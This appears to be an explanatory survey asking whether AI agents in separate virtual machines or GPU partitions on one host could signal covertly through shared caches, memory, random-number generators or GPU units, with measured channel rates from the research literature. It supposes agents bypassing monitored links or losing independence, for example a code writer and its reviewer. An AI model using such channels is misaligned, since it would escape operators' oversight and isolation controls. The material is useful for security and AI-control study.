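# Can AI agents on the same machine signal covertly through shared hardware?

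## What do isolated agents still share, and how can that carry a signal?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or editing files. Companies that sell agents as a service run them in data centres. A single agent leaves most of a computer idle, so these companies put many agents on one physical machine, called the host. To isolate the agents, operators commonly give each one its own virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that creates the VMs, prevents each VM from accessing the others' memory and files.

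Suppose two agents run this way, in separate VMs on one host, with no network link between them and no shared files. The hypervisor's rules don't let either send the other anything, but the two still share hardware. Their programs may take turns on one processor core, and their data pass through the same memory, so a burst of work in one VM can slow the other slightly. Security researchers have understood since the 1970s that a change in speed can carry a message. They use the term "covert channel" for a path that two cooperating parties use to pass information, though nobody meant it for communication.

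Most of the research on such channels is about ordinary programs. It applies fairly directly to agents, because an agent in a VM acts on the hardware through the ordinary programs it runs. Agents differ in that their work is spread over more than one kind of machine and operators pack them very densely onto hosts.

### The two places where an agent runs

The model runs on accelerator chips, usually GPUs. The code the agent writes and the commands it issues run in a sandbox, a restricted environment on an ordinary processor. Separate software called the harness assembles the model's input, calls the model and passes on its requests for tools.

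Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) describe in *Tide* how current cloud platforms run agents. Each agent gets a microVM, a VM stripped down to start fast. The harness and tools run inside it, while the model runs outside in a separate service. One host serves many tenants, or customers of the cloud provider. Containers on a host share one operating-system kernel, so Wu and colleagues consider them too weak a boundary between tenants.

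*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers first put everything in one container, then moved the harness out so that only the sandbox runs the code their model Claude generates. A session gets a sandbox only if it needs one, and a single agent can direct several. The harness's position matters little for signaling through shared hardware, because in both designs the code an agent writes runs in the sandbox, and that code is the part that could load a processor on purpose or time its own progress. An agent with several sandboxes may have code running on several hosts at once.

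The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek runs its training and evaluation code on separate machines from its sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this code runs on trusted GPU servers, which a single guarded gateway connects to the machines that host the sandboxes. One unit of the system has nearly 160 of these host machines and reaches about 380,000 sandboxes at once, or more than 2,000 per machine. The paper also reports that single machines have run stably with 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers. The separation is incomplete because DSec also offers some sandboxes with a GPU, for short jobs such as testing GPU code, and in one mode several of these sandboxes share the same GPU.

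Two agents can therefore share a sandbox host, the accelerators that run the model, both, or neither. Separating agents on one kind of hardware does not separate them on the other. For example, agents whose sandboxes are in different racks may still send requests to the same model server.

### What a sandbox host has in common

A server processor contains many cores, each of which can run programs independently. DeepSeek tested its microVMs on machines with two 96-core processors. Many processors also use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two threads on one core at once, so the threads share the core's internal parts. Main memory is slow compared with a core, so chips include caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. Some caches belong to a single core, but the last-level cache, the largest on the chip, usually serves many cores. Everything on the chip also shares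 the connections to main memory.

*Time Protection* (2018), a proposal for operating systems that would prevent leaks through hardware, groups these parts by whether their capacity or their bandwidth is limited. Caches have limited capacity, so one program's data can displace another's. The connections between cores and memory have limited bandwidth, which is the amount of data they can move per second. Programs may compete for a part at the same time, as when they run on two cores that share the last-level cache, or use it in turn, as when they alternate on one core.

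The competition is easy to measure even when no program is trying to signal. Huang and colleagues ran a chess-playing application, in which each step has to finish quickly, alongside other work that took up between 10% and 50% of the machine. At the 50% level, each step took 45.2% longer than when the application ran alone. Giving the other work a lower priority helped by at most 3.4%, because a low-priority program can still occupy the other thread of the same core. Also keeping unrelated work off that second thread cut the slowdown to 17.3%. They attribute the rest mainly to lower clock speeds when many cores are busy and to competition for memory bandwidth and the last-level cache. They judged this slowdown tolerable and did not isolate memory bandwidth. That was reasonable for performance, but a 17% change in speed that depends on what else is running is large for someone worried about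 signalling.

Operators accept such effects because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model to answer. In DeepSeek's data, about 90% of sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. This makes it worthwhile to promise the sandboxes on a host more capacity than the host has, but the host can run short when several agents start heavy work at once. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies how this affects the agents' own results. It defines "tool-call fidelity" as how closely a command's running time and result on a crowded host match what they would be with its full share of resources. One test repeated ten commands ten times each under three allocations of processor and memory, and the smaller allocations made the commands slower and more variable.

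This can mislead an agent whose job is to make a program faster. Li and colleagues give the example of a measurement that requests ten cores but gets only six for most of its run. The agent would mistake the effect of its neighbours' activity for a property of its own code. They also found that some benchmark scores were higher on crowded hosts than with reserved resources, while others were lower. The timing test is cleaner evidence, because an agent's score can vary from run to run anyway. Still, it is clear enough that activity in one sandbox can affect what an agent in another observes, and then what it decides.

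These experiments measured the combined effect of many busy neighbours, or of a reduced allocation, rather than a covert channel, so they show little about how much one VM could deliberately convey to another. Researchers have measured that separately, with dedicated pairs of programs. The performance studies do show that the physical precondition for a covert channel holds in normal operation on the kind of machine that runs agents today.

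### What the model's side has in common

Agents can also share accelerators, because a model server processes requests from many users in batches to make better use of the chips. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes how requests in a batch compete for computation and memory bandwidth, and how agents' growing histories take up the accelerator's limited memory.

Part of that memory holds the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored results instead of recomputing them. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that in a service with many tenants, the lookup depends only on the text, not on who sent it. One tenant's request can therefore shorten the processing of another's later request.

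Ordinary processors matter here too, because common serving systems use the host's processor to split each request into tokens, the units in which a model works. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues, 2026) measured tokenization running beside a document-search workload. With all 96 hardware threads available, two widely used tokenizers took 1.6 and 2.3 times as long as they did alone. With only four cores, they took 27.4 and 12.2 times as long. The experiment did not include a VM boundary, so it shows how sensitive tokenization is to crowding but not how much a hypervisor would help.

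An agent's code runs on the sandbox's processor and can use it in any way the VM permits. The agent runs no code of its own on the accelerator, except in the special sandboxes with GPUs, so it affects that hardware only through the requests it causes and the text the model produces.

### The confinement problem

Whether software can fully separate programs was already a question in 1973, when Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer can check the output for evidence of a fault, but there will generally be no sign if the service secretly passes the data to its owner. Lampson used "the confinement problem" to mean the task of constraining a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

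He collected examples of how a confined program might leak information and sorted them into three groups. The program might use storage that the system maintains, such as a file that the program's owner can read later. It might encode information in a legitimate output, such as the amount of the bill for its services. Or it might use what he named covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". His example was the program's effect on the system's load, which another program could notice as a change in performance.

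Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because a confined program could then make no calls on any other program, and he counted even the system's routine handling of input, output and memory as calls. Someone has to trust the supervisor, the part of the system that runs everything else, to block every route. His argument about noise matters most for shared hardware. A program's effect on the system's performance may be tiny and mixed up with everybody else's, but if it is not zero, a suitable encoding can get information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson saw two responses. The supervisor could make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern set by the customer, for instance by slowing the program down, though he warned that this might be inefficient. Or the customer could tolerate some leakage and cap its rate.

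With two agents, the hypervisor plays the role of Lampson's supervisor and each agent is a confined program. Lampson's receiver could do as it liked with what it learned, but here the receiver is also confined. A secret that crosses from one VM to the other has therefore not yet left the operator's control, unless the second agent has an outlet that the first lacks. The crossing could still do harm. Virgil Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, stresses that covert channels matter for integrity as well as secrecy, because they can bring unauthorised instructions into a program and take confidential data out. Two agents that are supposed to work independently, such as one that writes code and one that reviews it, could lose that independence even if no secret is involved.

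Gligor also follows the definition in the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, under which a covert channel transfers information in violation of the system's security policy. Whether a hardware effect counts as a covert channel therefore depends on what the operator has forbidden. Signaling through the cache breaks the rules if the operator forbids all contact between two agents or permits it only over a monitored link. If the agents may talk freely, it breaks no rule, and such a slow path has no obvious use.

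Covert channels are easy to confuse with "information hiding". Jonathan Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reserves that term for parties who may communicate, but only about certain subjects, and who smuggle something extra into the permitted content. Agents that put coded meanings into ordinary messages on the monitored link would be doing this. Covert channels, in the sense used here, need no permitted message.

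### Cooperating and unwitting senders

A side channel can use exactly the same hardware as a covert channel, but its sender doesn't cooperate. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) describes a side channel as one that lets an attacker extract a secret as a by-product of innocent activity by the program that holds it. A covert channel that isn't also a side channel needs a program on the inside that actively leaks. An agent that learned from changes in its own speed that a stranger's VM was busy would be using a side channel. It would be a covert channel if the VM were busy in a pattern chosen for the agent to notice.

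Signalling is easier when the sender cooperates, because it can choose an effect that stands out from the noise and repeat it when it gets lost. An unwitting sender leaks only what its normal work happens to reveal. Some hardware may carry deliberate signals (covert channels) but not accidental leaks (side channels). In 2018, *Time Protection* reported that researchers had demonstrated covert channels, but no side channels, through interconnects of limited bandwidth. It suggested that side channels were probably impossible where only bandwidth consumption could be observed.

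*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) assumes a program that is trying to leak, because a defence that stops a deliberate sender also stops every accidental leak through the same mechanism. But protecting an innocent program's encryption keys, for example by changing how that program handles them, does not stop a neighbouring program from signalling deliberately. Much of the public attention to shared hardware since 2018 has gone to side channels, such as those behind the Spectre attacks on processors. A fix for one of those is weak evidence that two cooperating agents can't signal to each other.

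### Stored values and elapsed time

Researchers also divide covert channels by what the receiver observes. In Gligor's account, a storage channel is one where one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads from it. In a timing channel, the first process varies its use of some resource, and the second observes a change in response time. Millen remembers an early storage channel in a secure operating system under development at the research organisation MITRE. He had just finished a mathematical proof that the system satisfied its security model, but a program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a program without access could detect this.

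In 1973, Lampson kept storage channels separate from covert ones, but current usage, as Millen notes, counts both storage and timing channels as covert. Gligor distinguishes between storage and timing channels only for consistency with the official criteria, and says they don't differ fundamentally in theory. Buckley and colleagues cite a similar view from 1991, that the distinction describes how a channel is exploited more than the channel itself. Millen jokes about a channel that used the position of a disk's arm, which specialists could not agree how to classify.

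In practice, the distinction between storage and timing channels still tells an operator where to look. System software controls storage, so engineers can list the stored values that two programs might both reach and remove them. For seL4, a small operating-system kernel, they have formally proved that no storage channels exist. When Buckley and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had an equivalent proof for timing. Caches and similar parts make this difficult because they don't change any program's results, and the official processor description that software relies on mostly leaves them out. They exist to make typical work faster, so their state will always affect how long things take unless the system takes deliberate steps to prevent it.

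Channels between VMs work because one VM's use of a shared hardware component changes how fast another VM can use it. A sender can therefore partly control the receiver's speed by varying its own use, and the receiver can learn something about what the sender did by measuring that speed.

Gligor called channels of this type fundamental. A designer can remove the disk-quota channel by rewriting the quota rules, but Gligor argued that some covert channel will exist under any software specification as long as programs share processors, memory and the connections between them. Later work on dividing hardware between programs narrows this claim, because a part no longer counts as shared if each program has its own or the system resets it between users.

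### How much a noisy channel can carry

If some channel nearly always exists, the useful question is how much it carries. Other VMs on the host use the same hardware, and their activity changes the receiver's speed too, so some bits arrive wrong. The share that does is the error rate. A sender can compensate by adding redundancy, extra bits from which the receiver detects and repairs mistakes, but those bits take up time that could have gone to the message. Gligor defines the capacity of a channel as its highest possible error-free rate in bits per second. (The literature often says "bandwidth" for the same thing, a loose use of a term that engineers measure in hertz.)

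For a channel that sends s raw bits per second with error rate e, information theory gives the capacity as

C = s(1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about each bit after it arrives. With no errors, H is 0 and the capacity equals the raw rate. With an error rate of one half, H is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received bits are no more accurate than random guesses.

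For a channel that sends 1,000 bits per second with 10% errors, the first term of H is 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.332, and the second is 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.137. They add up to 0.469, so C = 1,000 × (1 − 0.469), or about 531 bits per second. Each second, 900 bits arrive intact, but the receiver does not know which ones, and identifying them uses up 369 of the 900. The remaining 531 can carry about 66 characters of plain text per second.

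The formula is consistent with Lampson's remark about small effects. Even if the sender's influence is faint, an error rate slightly below one half gives a capacity above zero, so the message can get through given enough time. Capacity is an upper limit that practical codes approach but don't quite reach.

The calculation also assumes that bit errors are independent, that a 0 is as likely to be misread as a 1, and that no bits are lost. On a busy host, disturbances from other VMs come in bursts, and the receiver may miss a bit or count one twice, errors that e does not include. C is therefore better suited to comparing published measurements on a common scale than to predicting what a particular pair of VMs would achieve. Even that comparison requires both the raw rate and the error rate, because a channel with a given raw rate could carry information at nearly that rate or carry almost none.

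## What rates have been measured between virtual machines?

Published rates for covert channels between programs on one host range from about one bit per half-hour to more than ten million bits per second. Most of that spread comes from which part of the hardware the two programs shared, whether they ran in VMs, and how busy the machine was. Researchers also measure rates differently. Some report the raw rate, others the capacity they calculated from it, and others the speed at which a whole file arrived intact. Rates below are in bits per second (bit/s), thousands of bits per second (kbit/s) or millions of bits per second (Mbit/s). Several of the papers instead use kilobytes per second, each equal to 8 kbit/s.

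### From 0.2 to 100 bits per second, 2009 to 2012

Researchers first measured such channels in a commercial cloud in 2009, on Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). *An Exploration of L2 Cache Covert Channels in Virtualized Environments* (Xu, Bailey and colleagues, 2011) recounts the results. The fastest of the three channels used the level-two (L2) cache, a store between the cores and main memory, and carried 0.2 bit/s, or one character of plain text every 40 seconds. The memory bus, which connects processors to main memory, carried 0.006 bit/s, and a shared hard disk carried 0.0005 bit/s. The bus and disk channels were quick demonstrations that nobody had tried to speed up, so their rates are weak evidence of how much those parts could carry.

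Xu and colleagues measured how fast the cache channel could transmit. On their own machine, with both VMs confined to one core, it reached 215 bit/s with 5.12% of bits wrong. On EC2 it averaged 3.20 bit/s with 9.28% wrong. Rates there ranged from 1.27 to 10.46 bit/s, and error rates from zero to 28%. The team concluded that the channel could leak passwords and keys but not much more.

In *Whispers in the Hyper-space* (2012), Wu, Xu and Wang argued against the common view that the low rates measured through the cache on EC2 made covert channels harmless. They calculated that the average cache result on EC2 amounted to a capacity of only 1.77 bit/s, close to the 1 bit/s that the US Defense Department's old criteria for secure computers had treated as acceptable. But they thought the cache was the wrong part to judge by, because virtualisation happened to disturb it badly, so they tested the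 memory bus instead. Every processor in the machine uses the bus, so the two VMs don't need to share a core or even a chip. They measured over 700 bit/s in the laboratory, with very few errors, and over 100 bit/s on EC2. *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), by Maurice, Weber and colleagues, gives the error rate of the EC2 version as 0.75%.

The best rate measured on EC2 rose about 500-fold in three years. The channels that reached 0.2 and 3.2 bit/s used the same hardware component, and the next increase came from a component that the 2009 team had measured at 0.006 bit/s. A low early measurement is therefore weak evidence that a component is safe.

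### Hundreds of kilobits per second, 2015 to 2017

The next increase came mainly from using the last-level cache, which programs on different cores can use at the same time. The 2011 channel, by contrast, worked best when two VMs took turns on one core. Maurice and colleagues list several cache channels between VMs that predate their own work. The fastest, from 2015, ran at 600 kbit/s in a laboratory with a 1% error rate, but they doubt that it was of much practical use. The 1% counts a lost or added bit as a single error, but each one shifts all the bits after it, so the receiver misreads many of those too.

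Channels through main memory reached similar rates a year later, in 2016. Until then, the only known channel that worked between separate processors, without the VMs having any memory contents in common, was the bus channel of 2012. *DRAMA* (Pessl, Gruss and colleagues, 2016) put that channel's raw rate at 38 kbit/s, or about 750 bit/s after error correction. The paper also described a much faster channel in the memory modules, where access time depends partly on what other programs have just accessed. This channel required only that both VMs had some of their data on the same module, and it worked even though the hypervisor kept each VM from accessing the other's data.

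Pessl's team measured a covert channel between VMs on two machines. On a server with two processors, one for the sending VM and one for the receiving VM, the channel reached 596 kbit/s with 0.4% of bits wrong. On a mostly idle desktop, the best setting gave 411 kbit/s with 4.1% of bits wrong, a capacity of 309 kbit/s after accounting for errors. Between ordinary programs without VMs, the same channel had a capacity of 1.6 Mbit/s on the server and 2.1 Mbit/s on the desktop. Virtualisation thus reduced capacity by roughly two-thirds on the server and six-sevenths on the desktop. This is the cleanest available comparison of a covert channel with and without a VM boundary, because the same team ran both tests on the same hardware.

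Maurice and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tried these fast channels on a busy machine or in a real cloud. They disagreed with earlier authors, who had assumed either that noise would defeat a cache channel or that standard error correction would fix it. On EC2, they sent 9 megabytes of image data between two VMs through the last-level cache at 362 kbit/s, which took a little over three minutes and produced no errors. The channel was reliable enough to carry a remote-login session, which even a tiny error rate would have broken.

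They then ran web servers and memory-intensive test programs on all three of the VMs they had rented, and the rate fell to 299 kbit/s. Under the heaviest load, from eight copies of the test program in the third VM, it fell to 274 kbit/s, still without errors. In that run, the heavy load began after the two VMs had made contact. When it was running from the start, they failed to make contact.

The EC2 record rose from 0.2 bit/s to 362,000 bit/s in eight years, but the test conditions changed as well as the channel. The 2011 team rented small VMs, each with a fraction of one processor, on machines shared with other customers. The 2017 team rented a whole host, which guaranteed that their VMs would share it, gave each VM eight processor threads, and generated all the competing load themselves. Their result is the best evidence that a reliable, fast channel can exist on a cloud provider's hardware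 and hypervisor, but it is weaker evidence about hosts shared with other customers.

By 2017 researchers had built faster cache channels, up to about 4 Mbit/s, but these required the two programs to share some memory, such as a library that the system stores only once. Cloud providers commonly switch off the merging of identical memory between VMs for security reasons, as both the Maurice and Pessl teams note. The merging itself can also carry a signal. Pessl and colleagues cite one such channel that ran at 90 bit/s, or 40 bit/s when the machine was short of memory.

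### A processor flaw and a random-number generator

The channels so far exploit processors that work as intended. In *ZombieLoad*, Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues (2019) discovered a defect in Intel processors that let a program pick up values another program on the same core had just read from memory. They were mainly interested in stealing data from programs that did not cooperate, but they also measured the defect as a covert channel between two VMs on one core. It carried up to 26.8 kbit/s in the laboratory and 1.99 kbit/s in an unnamed public cloud, both without errors.

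In *Osiris*, Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) used software to search for new side channels. It generated combinations of processor instructions and tested whether the running time of one depended on whether another had run before it. In more than 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, it found four previously unreported side channels. One involves the hardware random-number generator, which a chip's cores share. This channel carried 95.2 bit/s between VMs on Amazon's cloud, and at best it reached 1 kbit/s.

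That is slow compared with cache channels, but this channel uses neither the caches nor main memory, so giving every VM its own share of both would not close it. The search was limited to single instructions and still found four previously unknown channels, so the list of shared parts that can carry a signal is probably incomplete.

### Megabits per second, without virtual machines

The highest figure for two programs with no memory contents in common comes from ordinary programs rather than virtual machines. In *BandwidthBreach*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran two programs on the two threads of a single core, on a desktop processor with SMT. The programs competed for the connections between levels of cache. Two versions of the channel reached capacities of 10.02 and 10.37 Mbit/s, which are maxima calculated from raw rates of 18 and 20 Mbit/s with about one bit in ten wrong. When the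 team kept errors under 5%, the capacity was about 7 Mbit/s. Running a memory-intensive program alongside the sender reduced the best figure for one version from 10.02 to 9.18 Mbit/s. Their comparison with earlier work lists one faster channel, Streamline, with a capacity of 13.57 Mbit/s, but it needs common memory contents.

No VM boundary separated the two programs. If virtualisation slowed this channel as much as it slowed the memory channel of 2016, the rate would still be above 1 Mbit/s, but that is a guess. Whether the channel matters also depends on whether two VMs ever share a core. Cloud providers often prevent this, and in 2012 Wu and colleagues already described SMT as commonly disabled on virtualised servers. On DeepSeek's sandbox hosts, however, unrelated work could occupy the second thread of a core.

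In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues also used competition for cache bandwidth alone to identify the secret bits of an older encryption program with about 97% accuracy, in a set-up that coordinated the two programs. This showed that bandwidth alone can create a side channel, which *Time Protection* had doubted. They also cite earlier work that used the ring linking the cores of some Intel chips to create both a covert channel of about 4 Mbit/s and a side channel.

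*Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (Swaminathan, 2025) kept errors below 4% on real processors, but its two programs ran under one operating system and had access to the same files, unlike isolated VMs. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (Oh and Sasaki, 2026) relied entirely on simulation. It modelled a proposed type of last-level cache that saves space by storing two pieces of data in compressed form as one. Reading a compressed piece takes slightly longer, and a channel using this delay carried 2.9 Mbit/s between two simulated cores, with 0.98% of bits wrong. A conventional cache channel, simulated on an uncompressed cache of the same size, carried 220 kbit/s at a similar error rate.

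A feature that designers proposed to fit more data on the chip made the simulated channel 13 times faster. This comparison between the two caches is more useful than the absolute rate, because the simulated machine had two cores and each of the two programs had one to itself.

### The results side by side

The capacity column applies the formula from the previous section. A dash means that the row has no numerical error rate to calculate with.

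| Year | Source | Shared part | Setting | Rate | Error rate | Capacity | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Earlier team, in Xu and colleagues | L2 cache | EC2 | 0.2 bit/s | – | – | Approximate |
| 2011 | Xu and colleagues | L2 cache, same core | Laboratory VMs | 215 bit/s | 5.12% | 152 bit/s | Average at the fastest setting |
| 2011 | Xu and colleagues | L2 cache | EC2 | 3.20 bit/s | 9.28% | 1.77 bit/s | Average; best run 10.46 bit/s |
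| 2012 | Wu and colleagues | Memory bus | Laboratory VMs | Over 700 bit/s | Very low | – | After error correction |
| 2012 | Wu and colleagues | Memory bus | EC2 | Over 100 bit/s | 0.75% | About 94 bit/s | Transmission rate |
| 2016 | Pessl and colleagues | Memory modules, separate processors | Laboratory VMs, server | 596 kbit/s | 0.4% | 574 kbit/s | Best reported setting |
| 2016 | Pessl and colleagues | Memory modules | Laboratory VMs, idle desktop | 411 kbit/s | 4.1% | 309 kbit/s | Peak capacity |
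| 2017 | Maurice and colleagues | Last-level cache | EC2, host reserved for the test | 362 kbit/s | 0% | 362 kbit/s | Sustained over 9 megabytes |
| 2017 | Maurice and colleagues | Last-level cache | Same, heaviest load | 274 kbit/s | 0% | 274 kbit/s | Sustained once contact was made |
| 2019 | Schwarz and colleagues | One core, through a processor flaw | Laboratory VMs | 26.8 kbit/s | 0% | 26.8 kbit/s | Peak |
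| 2019 | Schwarz and colleagues | One core, through a processor flaw | Unnamed public cloud | 1.99 kbit/s | 0% | 1.99 kbit/s | Average of 1,000 measurements |
| 2021 | Weber and colleagues | Random-number generator | Amazon's cloud | 95.2 bit/s | – | – | Transmission rate |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Cache connections, same core | Laboratory, no VMs | 20 Mbit/s | 10.4% | 10.37 Mbit/s | Calculated peak |
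| 2026 | Oh and Sasaki | Proposed compressed last-level cache | Simulation, no VMs | 2.9 Mbit/s | 0.98% | 2.7 Mbit/s | Best setting with under 1% errors |

The length of a test matters as much as whether the result is reported as a peak. Maurice and colleagues kept their channel running for minutes, long enough to cover most of what happens on a working machine. Each simulated transfer in the 2026 work sent only 5,000 bits, which takes less than 2 milliseconds at 2.9 Mbit/s. The operating system on a busy real machine can pause a program for longer than that.

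### Why laboratory and cloud figures differ

Three of the studies measured essentially the same channel in a laboratory and in the cloud. The rate was lower in the cloud by a factor of about 67 in 2011, about 7 in 2012 and about 13 in 2019, though the causes varied.

In 2011, the main cause of the low rate was scheduling, the hypervisor's decisions about which VM runs on which core and when. Amazon's small VMs could use at most 40% of a processor's time, and the hypervisor kept moving them among four cores. About half the time, a VM stayed on one core for no more than 10 milliseconds. Two VMs on the same host therefore often had no cache in common, and only 10.5% of the transmission time went into useful measurements. Xu and colleagues estimated that the rate would have been about 11.7 bit/s if every measurement had been useful, and their best run came close to that. They attributed at most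 10% of the loss to the difference in hardware. Amazon's scheduler was presumably designed to use its machines efficiently, and suppressed the channel as a side effect.

Cache channels could carry hundreds of kilobytes per second between programs on an ordinary SMT processor, but only a few bits per second between VMs. Besides the scheduling, Wu and colleagues blamed the extra layer of address translation that a hypervisor adds. A program in a VM can't easily tell which part of the cache its data will occupy, so it has less control over what the other side sees. They also noted that on some processors of the time, not all the cores on a chip shared a cache. None of these obstacles was permanent, and by 2015 rates between VMs had reached hundreds of kilobits per second. When every core on a chip shares a last-level cache, it matters much less which core a VM is on.

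The 2017 channel worked between cores on the same chip but not between processors, so on a server with two processors it would fail whenever the hypervisor put the VMs on different ones. The memory channels of 2012 and 2016 don't have that limit. The rates in the table suggest that a more distant shared part doesn't necessarily make a channel slower. The channel through memory modules between two processors was faster in the laboratory than the last-level cache channel was on EC2.

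Interruptions are a separate problem, since a program that isn't running can neither send nor receive. On a lightly loaded desktop processor, Maurice and colleagues found that pauses lasted 10 microseconds on average and took up less than one millisecond of each second. Under heavy load, single pauses grew to several milliseconds, and the program could be paused for several hundred milliseconds of every second. The channel loses bits while the receiver is paused and picks up false ones while the sender is paused. In one demonstration, the image that the team sent was unreadable until they dealt with the lost and added bits. After that, only 0.72% of the bits were wrong, and the picture was recognisable. An error rate that leaves out lost and added bits can therefore make an almost useless channel look good.

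Other programs also disturb the shared last-level cache itself. The same team measured this on a laptop processor, where each section of the cache holds 12 entries. Between two checks, other programs displaced an average of 0.38 entries per section on a quiet system, 3.89 while a high-definition video played, and 10.41 while a memory-intensive test program ran.

The effect of other VMs' activity depends heavily on the channel. In the 2011 laboratory tests, Xu's team added a third VM on the same core, running an online auction site with up to 320 simulated users. The bit rate fell only from 85.86 to 81.19 bit/s, and the team concluded that neighbours' work had very limited effect. (The drop looks larger in Maurice and colleagues' summary table, which compares the result with the third VM to the 215 bit/s measured at a faster setting.) But the error rate rose from about 1% to about 28%. By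 the capacity formula, the rate the channel could reliably carry fell from roughly 79 to 12 bit/s, or about 85%.

By the same measure, the heaviest load in the 2017 cloud tests removed 24%, and the background program in the 2023 tests removed 8%. The loads were different, so the comparison is rough, but the results fit the test conditions. The auction site took turns with the sender and receiver on a single core and could overwrite the cache between their turns, while the 2017 VMs had several processor threads each. The 2017 channel could also resend data that failed to arrive. In a laboratory test between VMs, making that channel error-free reduced its speed by about a tenth compared with using no error correction.

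Hardware explains the 2019 gap between the laboratory and cloud rates. The faster laboratory version of the channel relied on an optional feature of newer Intel processors that the cloud machine didn't offer, so Schwarz and colleagues had to use a slower version there. Processor design affects the other results too. The 2017 cache channel required a last-level cache that holds a copy of everything in the smaller caches, so its rate can't be applied to processors that work differently. Even within one laboratory, the 2016 memory channel was faster on the desktop than on the server when run without VMs, but slower on the desktop when run with them.

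For hosts that run AI agents, the main gap in this record is the lack of tests on crowded machines. The laboratory tests between VMs and the best-documented cloud test used two or three VMs each. DeepSeek's 800 microVMs on a 192-core machine come to about four per core, and they have to take turns when several are busy, as the VMs of 2011 did. Two agents on such a host would probably get less than the 362 kbit/s measured in 2017, and their rate would vary with how busy the other VMs were. The rate seems unlikely to fall back to a few bits per second, because many cores share the last-level cache and the memory modules, and a VM can move between those cores without losing access to them.

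## Do AI accelerators have such channels too?

GPUs have covert channels too, and the fastest published one is faster than every processor channel in the previous section. Measured rates range from 20 bit/s between two GPUs to 44 Mbit/s inside a single GPU. But in nearly all of these experiments, at least one of the two parties ran its own program on a GPU, which an agent that only sends text to a model can't do.

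### Ways of sharing a GPU

A data-centre GPU can have a hundred or more compute units. Each has its own small cache, and all share a larger L2 cache and the GPU's memory. *Behind Bars*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Gu, Levine and colleagues, explains that programs normally take turns on an NVIDIA GPU. Operators can also run programs at the same time with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), or divide the GPU into fixed parts with its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature.

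A server often contains several GPUs, so an operator can give each job its own. Even then, the GPUs may have direct links to each other, and they all exchange data with the host's main memory.

### Two programs on one GPU

In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) built a covert channel between two processes that ran under MPS and shared no data. They placed a sender and a receiver on every compute unit. The circuit that handles a compute unit's reads and writes can serve only a few at once, so heavy use by one process delays the other. The channel carried 44.0 Mbit/s on NVIDIA's H100, with under 1% of bits wrong, and 27.0 and 20.0 Mbit/s on the older A100 and V100. Han and Talbot attribute the increase to newer GPUs having more compute units and needing less time per bit on each one.

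The H100 figure is the total for 132 compute units, or about 333 kbit/s each. Maurice and colleagues measured a similar rate, 362 kbit/s, through the last-level cache on EC2. The GPU channel is faster overall mainly because it combines many parallel channels.

MPS also gives little protection against plain interference. In the same study, one group of 32 threads slowed another program's matrix multiplication by up to 750 times on the A100. No VM boundary separated the two processes, so the results don't show what virtualisation would change.

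### What MIG separates, and what still crosses

MIG splits a GPU into instances, up to seven on an H100, each with its own compute units, section of the L2 cache, and memory controllers and channels. Because instances have separate compute units, they don't share the circuit that Han and Talbot's channel relies on. Gu and colleagues confirmed that a program in one instance can't push another instance's data out of the L2 cache, which rules out the usual cache channel.

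They did find that one operation, the memory barrier, affects other instances. It makes a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it begins later ones. Barriers in one instance apparently cause work in the cache sections of all the others, and certain reads there take slightly longer, by an average of 0.7% in one test.

That small effect gave a capacity of up to 1.57 kbit/s on an H100. Jobs in other instances also issue barriers, which the receiver can't distinguish from the sender's. With one additional job, the capacity fell to between 0.97 and 1.30 kbit/s, and with two, to between 0.77 and 0.93 kbit/s, depending on how often those jobs started GPU programs. The best published capacity on an H100 is more than 25,000 times lower with MIG than with MPS. But the two channels work differently, and this compares only what researchers have found so far, so a faster channel may exist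 under MIG.

Starting a GPU program on the H100 issues barriers, and one run of a small language model did this about 19,000 times. This creates a side channel in addition to the covert channel. From a neighbouring instance, Gu's team could tell with about 94% accuracy which of 20 language models was running. For one model that handled a single request at a time, they inferred the exact length of the answer in 97.4% of cases. On the older A100 and A30, starting a program issues no barriers, so the side channel doesn't work. The covert channel still does, because a cooperating sender can cause barriers in other ways.

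*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more covert channels between MIG instances on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a module that combines a 72-core processor with a GPU. The GPU counts how often it uses each region of the processor's memory. The driver, the system software that operates the GPU, moves heavily used regions into the GPU's own memory. All instances share the same 256 counters and the same driver. A channel through the counters carried 8.5 kbit/s with an error rate of 1.5%, or 15.5 kbit/s with about 5%. A channel through delays in the driver carried 8.1 kbit/s with 4% errors, but the message got through in only about half the runs. These error rates, like the one for the 2015 cache channel, count a lost or added bit as a single error.

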